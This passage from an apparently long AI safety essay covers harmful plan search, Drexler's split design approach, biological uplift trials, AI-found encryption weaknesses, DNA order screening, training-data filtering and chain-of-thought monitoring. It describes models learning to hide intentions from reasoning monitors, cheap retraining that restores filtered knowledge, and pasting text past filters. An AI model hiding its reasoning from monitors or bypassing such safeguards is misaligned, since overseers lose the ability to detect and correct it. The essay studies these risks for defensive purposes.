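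People can therefore rely on the result of an extremely hard search without understanding it or trusting the system that helped find it. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, but experts still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. Checking the theorem statement is far less work than reading the proof. Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis looks right, at least about accepting the answer.

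The check covers only the proof, not what Claude did during the search or what the same model would do with a different task. In 2021 Ngo had in mind a system trained to prove theorems and perhaps nothing else. The system that helped prove this one was a general-purpose language model, and models of that family also run as agents that fill in web forms. This fits Yudkowsky's analogy of red and blue cars fairly well. It also fits Ngo's later hope that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world, even if they weren't narrow. Humans came to dominate the planet without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, whereas AI systems have helped prove a theorem first and may never dominate the planet.

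The result is weaker evidence about founding companies or curing cancer. Unlike a proof, a company has to succeed against competitors, and a cancer treatment can harm patients.

### Which plans to count

The claim that most successful plans are harmful is only definite once someone specifies how to count plans. Wentworth counts over the space of all possible plans. Suppose an acceptable plan must respect 20 things that people care about, and half of all successful plans respect each one, independently of the others. Then only one successful plan in 2²⁰, or about a million, respects them all. Someone who asked for 100 plans and read them all would have about a 0.01% chance of finding an acceptable one. This is Wentworth's reply to people who imagine that perhaps half of an oracle's 100 plans would be reasonable.

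However, no real planner picks at random from all successful plans. A language model learns from human writing, in which plans for curing cancer are mostly research proposals. If its plans meet each of the 20 requirements 95% of the time, then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, meet them all. That is more than 300,000 times the share calculated for random selection, because the two calculations assume different sources of plans.

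That would largely settle the matter if people only wanted plans that resemble human ones, but they also want plans that work. Selecting for success changes how common each kind of plan is. The table shows what happens when someone keeps only the plans that would succeed from a hypothetical planner that proposes an ordinary plan 999 times in 1,000 and a plan for seizing power once.

| | Ordinary plans that succeed | Power-seizing plans that succeed | Power-seizing share of the successes |
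|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 | About 0.2% |
| Very hard task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | About 50% |

The planner is the same in both rows, and the numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Soares expected that systems that recombine familiar patterns could not produce plans strong enough to matter, and that more capable planners would behave quite differently. He read Ngo as thinking that ordinary plans could accomplish a lot. In the table, the disagreement is about how often ordinary plans succeed at the tasks people most need done. Soares admitted that language models had already surprised him by getting as far as they had, and the Riemann proof is another such surprise.

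Gathering power also isn't always harmful. If the purchasing agent proposes signing up a second film supplier, the company gains bargaining power and Norpack loses a little, which is ordinary business. Wentworth's claim is about plans that keep acquiring resources with no regard for anyone affected. Drexler observes that engineers normally use limited materials, time and money for limited ends. If a planner's score falls whenever a plan exceeds its budget, a plan that seizes power to design a bridge will score poorly. The score has to penalize the right things, though, and a budget in dollars leaves out the harm to a small supplier that the plan puts out of business.

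### When checking is easier than finding

Some things are far easier to check than to find. Reviewers of a plan have to check both whether it works and whether it does anything else.

| Output | Does it work? | Does it do anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Play on and see | No, if the rules allow it |
| A formal proof | A program checks every step | No, apart from what people do with the knowledge |
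| A cancer drug | Trials measure it | Trials catch many side effects, if they last long enough |
| A fusion generator | Build one | Nobody can list every other use |
| A plan for buying film | Compare the costs after a year | The damage may take longer than a year to appear |

Proof checking succeeds mostly because of the last column. A theorem is either true or false, and accepting it requires no other change in the world. (A correct result can still be harmful to know, for example if it breaks a widely used code.) The user could confirm that the generator worked by switching it on, but the disaster came from the other column, which has no natural end.

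A reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate suggested that people could test designs for microscopic machines in simulations and isolated environments, even if they could never have invented those designs themselves. This works when the feared harm would show up in the test. A drug trial can reveal liver damage, but testing whether the generator worked as a generator would not have revealed the harm. Testing is also a form of execution, so it is safe only for plans whose early steps can fail without doing much damage. For example, the company can buy one month's film from a new supplier before moving the whole contract.

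The more common harmful plans are, the better a reviewer has to be. Suppose a reviewer refuses 90% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones. If half the plans are harmful, as in the very hard task above, 10% of the plans it approves will be harmful. If 0.2% are harmful, as in the easy task, about one in 5,000 approved plans will be. The same reviewer would be adequate for choosing a film supplier but quite inadequate for deciding how to rebuild the economy. The reviewer is also likely to do worse on the harder task, because the plans are harder to understand.

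Carrying out an approved plan can be very dangerous if ordinary plans almost never succeed and nobody can check for side effects. If either condition doesn't hold, the four-step argument is much weaker. It doesn't apply to proofs or chess moves, and it applies only weakly to most of what companies ask of their agents. It is hardest to dismiss for the ambitious, open-ended tasks Yudkowsky had in mind.

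### Design by separate parts

Drexler offers a way to do ambitious design work without a single powerful planner. He admits that a system able to discuss what people want, model the world and propose plans looks exactly like the dangerous AI of the standard warnings. But he denies that the work requires one system with a goal in the world. He divides engineering design into smaller jobs:

1. One part talks with the clients and turns their wishes, sketches and references to earlier designs into a rough concept.
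2. Another turns the concept into technical specifications.
3. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints.
4. Further systems screen the results and compare them with competing designs before anyone builds one.

Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. A single system would also have to do all these jobs, but the work would be hidden.

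No part has the job of improving itself or of steering the world towards some outcome. Developers select each part for how well it does its own task, and effort spent on anything else uses computing time and lowers performance. Drexler therefore expects development to remove such effort. His argument is a reasonable reply to the worry about a system that spends 1% of its effort on manipulation, as long as manipulation doesn't improve the system's score. It works well for the part that a simulation scores, but less well for the part that talks to clients, which may score better if it learns to steer them.

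Drexler applies the same reasoning to cancer. In an early version of a paper, Soares warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and deciding which projects to fund. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating them all as one task for one system to learn. The law also requires human oversight of the riskiest work, including experiments on patients. With the work divided this way, people would review a proposed molecule or trial rather than a complete plan for ending cancer.

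Dividing the work makes a harmful search less likely, and the parts are harder to turn into an agent than a single planner would be. It does less to guard against plans that are harmful if followed. Soares noted that when a group of people and AI systems keeps revising its approach until it succeeds, it is still following a plan in the sense that worried him. Dividing the work can also hide a danger, as it did with the five clerks.

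Drexler responds by proposing components that check plans for problems. Some would predict what people are likely to disapprove of and drop options with serious side effects. Others would explore each proposal's risks, failure modes and perverse consequences, and report them to users and regulators. Such a component would check whether the fusion generator could become a bomb even if the user never thought of it, and Wentworth wanted designers to arrange for this kind of check. Drexler concedes that oversight won't prevent every problem, because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm.

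Since Drexler wrote, developers have mostly built general-purpose models and given them particular roles through instructions or further training. When the same model fills two roles, both copies have the same abilities and are separated by what each receives and is allowed to do. A critic built from the same model as the designer may also overlook the same things. Companies can reduce this by using another developer's model as the critic, but models trained on similar text may still share some blind spots.

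The purchasing company could try this on a small scale. One model would turn the finance manager's wishes into requirements, a second would propose purchasing plans and simulate a year of orders under each, and a third would look for ways the plans could fail. The five clerks' plan, with one untried supplier and no spare film, would do badly once the simulation included a late delivery. But someone would have to include late deliveries, or the third model would need enough knowledge of how supply chains fail to raise the possibility.

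## Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

A model that looks for ways a plan could go wrong is as useful to someone who wants to cause those failures as it is to a company that wants to avoid them. In the cases so far, the people carrying out harmful plans were deceived, careless or badly placed to see the danger. But someone who wants to hurt people can get a workable plan from an entirely honest planner, and will approve it because of the harm it would do. As with the fusion generator, a gate on the system's actions has nothing to block, because a person carries out the plan.

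*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named the general problem. An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts are the potent ones. A dangerous planner with no tools would fit another of Bostrom's categories, the artificial intelligence hazard, where the threat comes mainly from how sophisticated a program's thinking is and not from the equipment it initially controls.

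### When the plan is the missing piece

Most information about how to do harm makes little difference, because few people lack only information. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the person has a workable plan, has the practical skill, gets the materials, can afford the money and time, and isn't caught. If these are independent, the chance of success is

*P* = *p*(plan) × *p*(skill) × *p*(materials) × *p*(money and time) × *p*(not caught).

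A perfect plan raises the first factor, *p*(plan), to 1, so it can multiply *P* by at most 1/*p*(plan). That limit is 1.11 if nine people in ten could get a workable plan from a library, and 100 if only one in a hundred could. The plan is therefore the scarce ingredient when people who have everything else would usually fail without it.

The other factors determine how much a hundredfold increase matters. If their product is one in a thousand, a perfect plan raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it is close to 1, a perfect plan raises the chance from 1% to near certainty. But the factors aren't independent, because a good adviser can also teach some of the skill and suggest cheaper materials, and easier plans may tempt more people to try.

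| Kind of harm | What someone needs besides the plan | Where a check could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a company with a forged supplier letter | A bank account and some nerve | The company's payment procedure |
| Making a dangerous virus | Laboratory skill, equipment, materials and months of work | Suppliers of the materials |
| Reading messages with an efficient attack on their encryption | A computer and a copy of the messages | Almost nowhere, once the attack is known |

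Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system's help than with other available means. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns that textbook.

### Novices in the laboratory

Most of the argument about uplift concerns biology, and researchers have now run controlled trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a real laboratory on tasks resembling steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers'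 safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group got instructions, and both had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). These results show no sign that AI helped, but nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

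The smaller measures suggest that AI may have helped. With AI, 69% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

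The results were poor partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice can't recognise these errors. The work also required tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A second study published the same month had a very different main result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Answers from people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as answers from people with only the internet. Four of the tests also had scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. The models often did better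 alone than when novices used them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more and more people could get enough rare knowledge to attempt a biological attack. Hong and colleagues conclude that tests of knowledge may overestimate what AI adds at the laboratory bench. Both can be right. The computer study measured something close to *p*(plan), which AI raised a lot. The laboratory trial measured something close to *p*(plan) × *p*(skill), and *p*(skill) stayed low. Neither measured the rest of the formula, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody was trying to avoid being caught.

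The main disagreement is about how long the skill barrier will last. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models make fewer mistakes with sequences and other tools may automate laboratory work. The models in both studies are well over a year old. Both studies also tested novices. A trained biologist already has the skill and might mainly lack the plan, so these trials can't show how much AI would help that person.

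### A result with no laboratory

In cryptography, reasoning alone can have large consequences outside the system that does it. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but no one has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. Finding such a method would not require a factory or laboratory.

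AI systems were finding such methods by mid-2026. In July, Anthropic reported that researchers using its Claude Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and had found a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results and that the proofs have computer-checkable versions. One paper describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that protects two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

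The attack's running time grows as *n*^(*O*(log *n*)), where *n* is the size of one component of the lattice. Without the hidden constants, this is roughly *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. For *n* = 256 that is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps, and doubling *n* raises it only to 2⁸¹. A search that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new method is therefore much faster for large enough *n*. At realistic sizes the constants can matter more, because a hidden factor of 16 in the exponent would turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than the 2²⁵⁶ steps of the slower search.

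This is roughly what the first outside reviewers found. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks would take far fewer, but are still hopelessly slow. The attack does well when *n* is large, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components. The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will ever reduce the work needed to break the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, also said it remained confident in them.

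Knowing an algorithm isn't always enough to use it, even in cryptography. This algorithm needs more computation than anyone will ever have, which prevents its use more reliably than any control on execution could.

#### The findings nobody has published

A second set of findings caused much more alarm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity centre confirmed the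 discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

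Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the new guidance with the NSA's standing advice and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, was more cautious in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. He said an efficient attack that runs on ordinary computers would be "fairly serious", but the announcements fit equally well with a better quantum attack, or with better error correction that would let a smaller quantum computer carry out the attack.

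### Why so little is left to gate

Suppose somebody publishes an efficient attack on a common kind of encryption. An attacker can run it as a program on a private computer, with no gate between the plan and its execution. The program is free to copy and takes no skill to run. The attacker also knows immediately whether it worked, because the message becomes readable. In the formula above, every factor except *p*(plan) is close to 1.

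Some of the execution has also already happened. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to decrypt later. If a rival recorded the purchasing company's encrypted emails last year, it needs only the algorithm to read what the company was prepared to pay for film. Changing the company's encryption now would not protect those emails.

Computing power is the one requirement that may remain scarce. The British official thinks criminals won't be able to use the discovery, which suggests that using it is currently expensive. But this protection tends to weaken as researchers improve attacks and computing gets cheaper.

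The remedy is to replace the encryption, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Britain's timetable for the highest-priority systems runs to the end of 2030. Until an organisation has moved, it is protected only if attackers lack the algorithm or can't afford to use it.

### A check at the DNA manufacturer

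Biology leaves more room for a gate, and the gate can be outside the AI system. Researchers who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it, and many of these companies screen orders. Software compares the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Staff review any match, check who the customer is and ask what the DNA is for. The company can then refuse the order.

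This gate works the same way whether the customer got the plan from a chatbot, a stolen model or a university library. Like a gate on payments, it is practical because it checks a well-defined object and doesn't need to interpret anyone's reasoning. Its main weakness is incomplete coverage. Not every manufacturer screens orders, and the rules the US government issued in 2024 bound federally funded researchers, not every seller. It therefore fails the standard of complete mediation, although screening most of the supply still raises a malicious customer's chance of being caught.

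Screening by sequence can also miss dangerous proteins, because proteins with different sequences can do the same job. AI design tools are good at producing such variants. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, led from Microsoft, published a study in *Science* that tested how well screening detects them. They used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening tools. They did not make any of the proteins. The tools did well on the original proteins but could not reliably detect the redesigned ones.

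The researchers told the makers of the tools and government officials in confidence, and worked with the makers on a fix before publishing. After the upgrades, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals. That figure depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, which are weaker evidence than laboratory tests. The remaining 3% matters, but if the misses are independent, a customer who orders two such variants would have a 99.9% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

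The design tools in the study were free for anyone to download, so no chatbot developer could have prevented their use by refusing to answer. Only a check at the point where someone tries to make the protein would help. That check works only because making a protein requires a supplier, so the same approach would not stop someone from making a code-breaking program, which requires none.

### Subjects on which developers restrict the text

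Leading AI developers don't rely on gates like this alone. They also restrict what their models will write on a few subjects, so they don't let the models plan freely there.

Anthropic based such a decision partly on uplift when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's safety framework requires stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In a small trial described in the model's system card, the safety report released with it, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it added classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. OpenAI took a similar precaution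 with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, using one monitor to identify conversations about biology and a second to judge whether the answer is safe to show.

Both decisions were based on text, before anyone had carried out a step. They make sense if displaying a plan counts as an effect, and it should, because a developer that waited for proof of finished work would not act until an attack had happened. The laboratory trial did find little uplift in finished work. It is less clear whether such filters stop determined people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used mid-2025 models with ordinary safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses.

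In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added cryptography to the list. According to their joint statement, they are tightening the safeguards on both the models they sell and those they keep in-house, to prevent them from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption.

The restrictions apparently extended beyond answers to research itself. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. By one account, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, though the company still published the lattice papers at the end of November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing such work and a first look at any significant findings. The agency responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology,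 contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It described its work with the companies as protecting them from foreign spies.

A filter on answers lets the model reason but withholds the result, whereas under a pause nobody runs the search. The case for a pause is that a result can be stolen once it exists. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. On that view, a file on a company's server is dangerous even if nobody has read it, and controlling only what the company releases doesn't remove the danger.

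### The case against holding knowledge back

Restricting dangerous knowledge also keeps it from people who would use it for protection. This is a serious drawback in cryptography, where people trust a system only after many capable attackers have failed to break it. The attack on HAWK was useful because it came before anyone depended on the scheme. CIRG welcomed Anthropic's lattice research and asked AI companies to share more of it, including which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts expect research controls to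 damage national security.

The weaknesses existed before any AI system found them, and another country's model may find them next year. If it does, a pause will have lost defenders a year they could have spent replacing vulnerable systems. This argument is convincing for doing research and issuing warnings, but weaker for publishing a working method, since defenders can change their encryption without knowing exactly how the attack works.

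Even so, secrecy about which algorithms are weak does harm. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, so organisations have to work from hints. He fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and rushed upgrades can take down important systems. The secret is also leaking. Valsorda's inference came from the government's own advice, and Soghoian notes that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of the same curves was "broken", in the cryptographers' broad sense of the word. This is an attention hazard, because an attacker who knows that a weakness exists, and roughly where, has a much better reason to pay for the search.

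The formula partly supports another objection, that dangerous information is usually public already and a model does no harm by repeating it. When the information is easy to find and use, *p*(plan) is already high. But the comparison group in Zhang and colleagues' study had the whole internet and still did far worse than people with AI. Finding scattered facts, recognising the right ones and putting them in order is much of what a planner does. Filters that ignore this will let through the help that matters most, but blocking every public fact will mainly inconvenience students. The line is also harder to draw because a series of answers can be harmful even when each one is harmless.

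The *Science* study offers a workable compromise for some cases. Its researchers repaired the screening tools before publishing the finding, and an international biosecurity organisation holds the sensitive data and decides who may have them. This approach requires a flaw that a few companies can repair quickly. Replacing encryption across the internet involves nearly everyone who runs a computer system, and a newly designed pathogen might have no treatment for years.

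## Limits on what a system learns, thinks about or says

A gate on actions acts only after the system has learned, reasoned and written its answer. If the answer itself is dangerous, as with an efficient attack on encryption, developers have to intervene earlier. They can keep some knowledge out of the system, keep it from thinking about some subjects, or restrict what it tells people.

### A learner that starts out ignorant

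Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes separating the ability to learn from knowledge of the world. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down. Drexler assumes that developers already have an AI system that can build better AI systems, but that nobody understands how it works inside. He proposes that they ask it for the smallest system that can still pass a broad set of tests after suitable teaching, rather than for a smarter successor, as they normally would.

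Compressing the system to a small size removes most of its knowledge. The smallest learner has no vocabulary, because vocabulary takes up a lot of space and a teacher can supply it later. The learner can't work out the vocabulary alone, because logic doesn't determine whether the people outside speak English or Chinese. It also can't derive Norpack's bank account number. If the number has eight digits, a random guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right. Any specific plan for acting in the world depends on many such facts, so compression should also remove hidden plans, even ones nobody could have recognised.

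Developers then teach each copy of the learner one specialty and keep a record of everything they supply, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might design hypersonic aircraft without knowing anything about language or politics. Since tasks also carry information, developers can start each copy from the same saved state for every task, so that it retains nothing from the last one.

Limiting what a system knows and remembers would prevent several of the failures that a gate misses. A specialist that knows nothing about people would struggle to manipulate them, and one that restarts from a saved state can't be misled by last month's note about a supplier's bank details. But a purchasing agent has to read letters, interpret contracts and anticipate what suppliers will do. The company could use a specialist that knows nothing about people to work out how to stack rolls of film on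 pallets, but for little else.

Drexler concedes that what a system can infer from a sample of everyday knowledge may be "extraordinarily hard to judge", and that safe specialists can combine into a risky system. His list of what the learner keeps is also a problem, because it includes mathematics and computer science, the subjects someone needs to break encryption. A superhuman theorem prover, one of Drexler's examples of a specialist, might find a way to do so even if it had no information about banks.

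Developers have mostly done the opposite and trained general models on a large share of everything people have written. Drexler also changed his position, according to *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*. He later argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still focus safely on one task, as translation software does. On this view, safety depends on keeping the task narrow, and limiting what the system knows adds little.

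### Leaving hazardous text out of training

A more modest version keeps the general model and removes only the most dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this for biology related to weapons. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the training data for those terms. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of them, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

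O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested both kinds of model with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The alternatives had to be hidden because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing should score 25%. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

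In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) from training data, so that one dangerous sentence wouldn't mean discarding a whole document. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss on biology. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

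#### What it costs to undo

Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and for stolen models. A stolen copy runs without the gate but still lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. Removing knowledge after training works less well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested various "unlearning" methods by examining public models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

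Someone with a copy of the model can also try to teach it what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues did this with up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, and their filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50, assuming the person already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

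Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Among models trained on the unfiltered data, larger ones were much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Models trained on the filtered data showed only 36% of that improvement with size, but 99% of the corresponding improvement on other proteins. Most of the loss was in the virus family that includes HIV, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost at most about $80 in computing.

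Filtering therefore does little against a laboratory with money, data and staff. It is a bigger obstacle for the novices in the uplift trials, who would have to collect specialist texts and retrain a model before they could start asking it questions.

#### Knowledge supplied later

A user can also get round the filter without any training, by pasting the missing text into the question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a paper containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that interferes with the model's internal processing of harmful text, did block this method. Combining retraining with supplied text defeated every defence they tested.

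They suggest that a model adds little if its user has to find the right document first. This is probably too reassuring, because novices with AI did much better in Zhang and colleagues' study than novices with only the internet.

The weakness is useful when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The model can lack the hazardous knowledge by default, and software can give it the relevant documents only when it is serving users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Vaccine researchers then regain some of the help that filtering removed.

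Filtering the training data can't remove a discovery that nobody has made yet. The recent findings about encryption weren't in any training data, and the mathematics behind them is ordinary enough that removing it would ruin the model for science and engineering. Filtering wouldn't have stopped the plan with the five clerks either, because every fact in it was harmless.

### Avoiding dangerous subjects

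In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected about 98% of the first usable solution to the alignment problem to consist of not thinking about subjects that the system doesn't need and that lie close to very dangerous inventions. The remaining 2% would be thinking about one dangerous subject without arriving at a strategy that kills people. He reasoned that solving a problem can make harmful strategies easy to find, whatever the developers wanted the solution for. He considered designing microscopic machines dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail.

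A system can easily do without knowledge of some subjects. The purchasing agent can compare suppliers without a detailed model of the finance manager's fears and habits, and if it never builds one, it is less able to choose advice for its effect on the manager. A gate on payments doesn't prevent the agent from choosing advice this way.

Avoiding dangerous problems is difficult because useful ones often share their methods. The Claude model that found the attack on lattices also found support for their security, and a cryptographer can't find such support without seriously attempting attacks. An agent that checks letters for forgery has to consider how a forger would write one. Yudkowsky's comparison with driving red and blue cars makes the same point. He allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem from many shallow patterns, without the general understanding that would carry over to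 other things. That would favour avoidance in subjects as isolated as mathematics, though cryptography shows that even mathematics isn't fully isolated.

A filter on thoughts also interrupts more harmless tasks than a filter on actions with the same error rate. Suppose a task takes 200 steps of reasoning and 5 actions, and each filter wrongly stops 1% of the harmless steps it checks, with each error independent of the others. About 95% of harmless tasks (0.99⁵) would run uninterrupted under the filter on actions, compared with about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) under the filter on thoughts.

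### Reading the reasoning without penalising it

Developers could instead try to train out dangerous thoughts by penalising a model when they appear in its written reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that such penalties can teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text while it continues to misbehave, which leaves the developer with less evidence of the problem.

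In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued more broadly that current models use written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks, so some of the steps that matter have to appear there. They called this a fragile opportunity for monitoring because it could disappear if developers reward reasoning for looking good or adopt designs that reason without words. They recommended that developers measure how informative the reasoning is and consider the results when training and releasing models.

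Letting an agent reason freely is compatible with monitoring its reasoning. A monitor can read the purchasing agent's reasoning and alert the finance manager without changing what the agent is able to consider. The gate can even hold a payment because the reasoning mentions hiding it from the manager, since this stops the payment without restricting the reasoning. Deleting the thought, or training the agent not to have it, would violate the principle because it restricts the reasoning itself.

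However, monitoring an agent's reasoning can unintentionally restrict what the agent writes. Suppose the company holds payments when the reasoning looks suspicious, and later trains the agent to get more payments through. Agents that write less revealing reasoning will score better. Much the same happens if developers keep adjusting a model's training until the monitor stops raising alarms. To avoid this, developers have to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, including verdicts that influence training indirectly through blocked actions.

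Reading the planner's reasoning should only make the gate stricter. If the reasoning describes a fraud, that is a good reason to stop a payment. But the gate should not release a payment because the reasoning looks innocent, since there are no grounds for trusting the planner's account of itself.

#### Below the written reasoning

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

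Models' written reasoning is already becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have more need for methods that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

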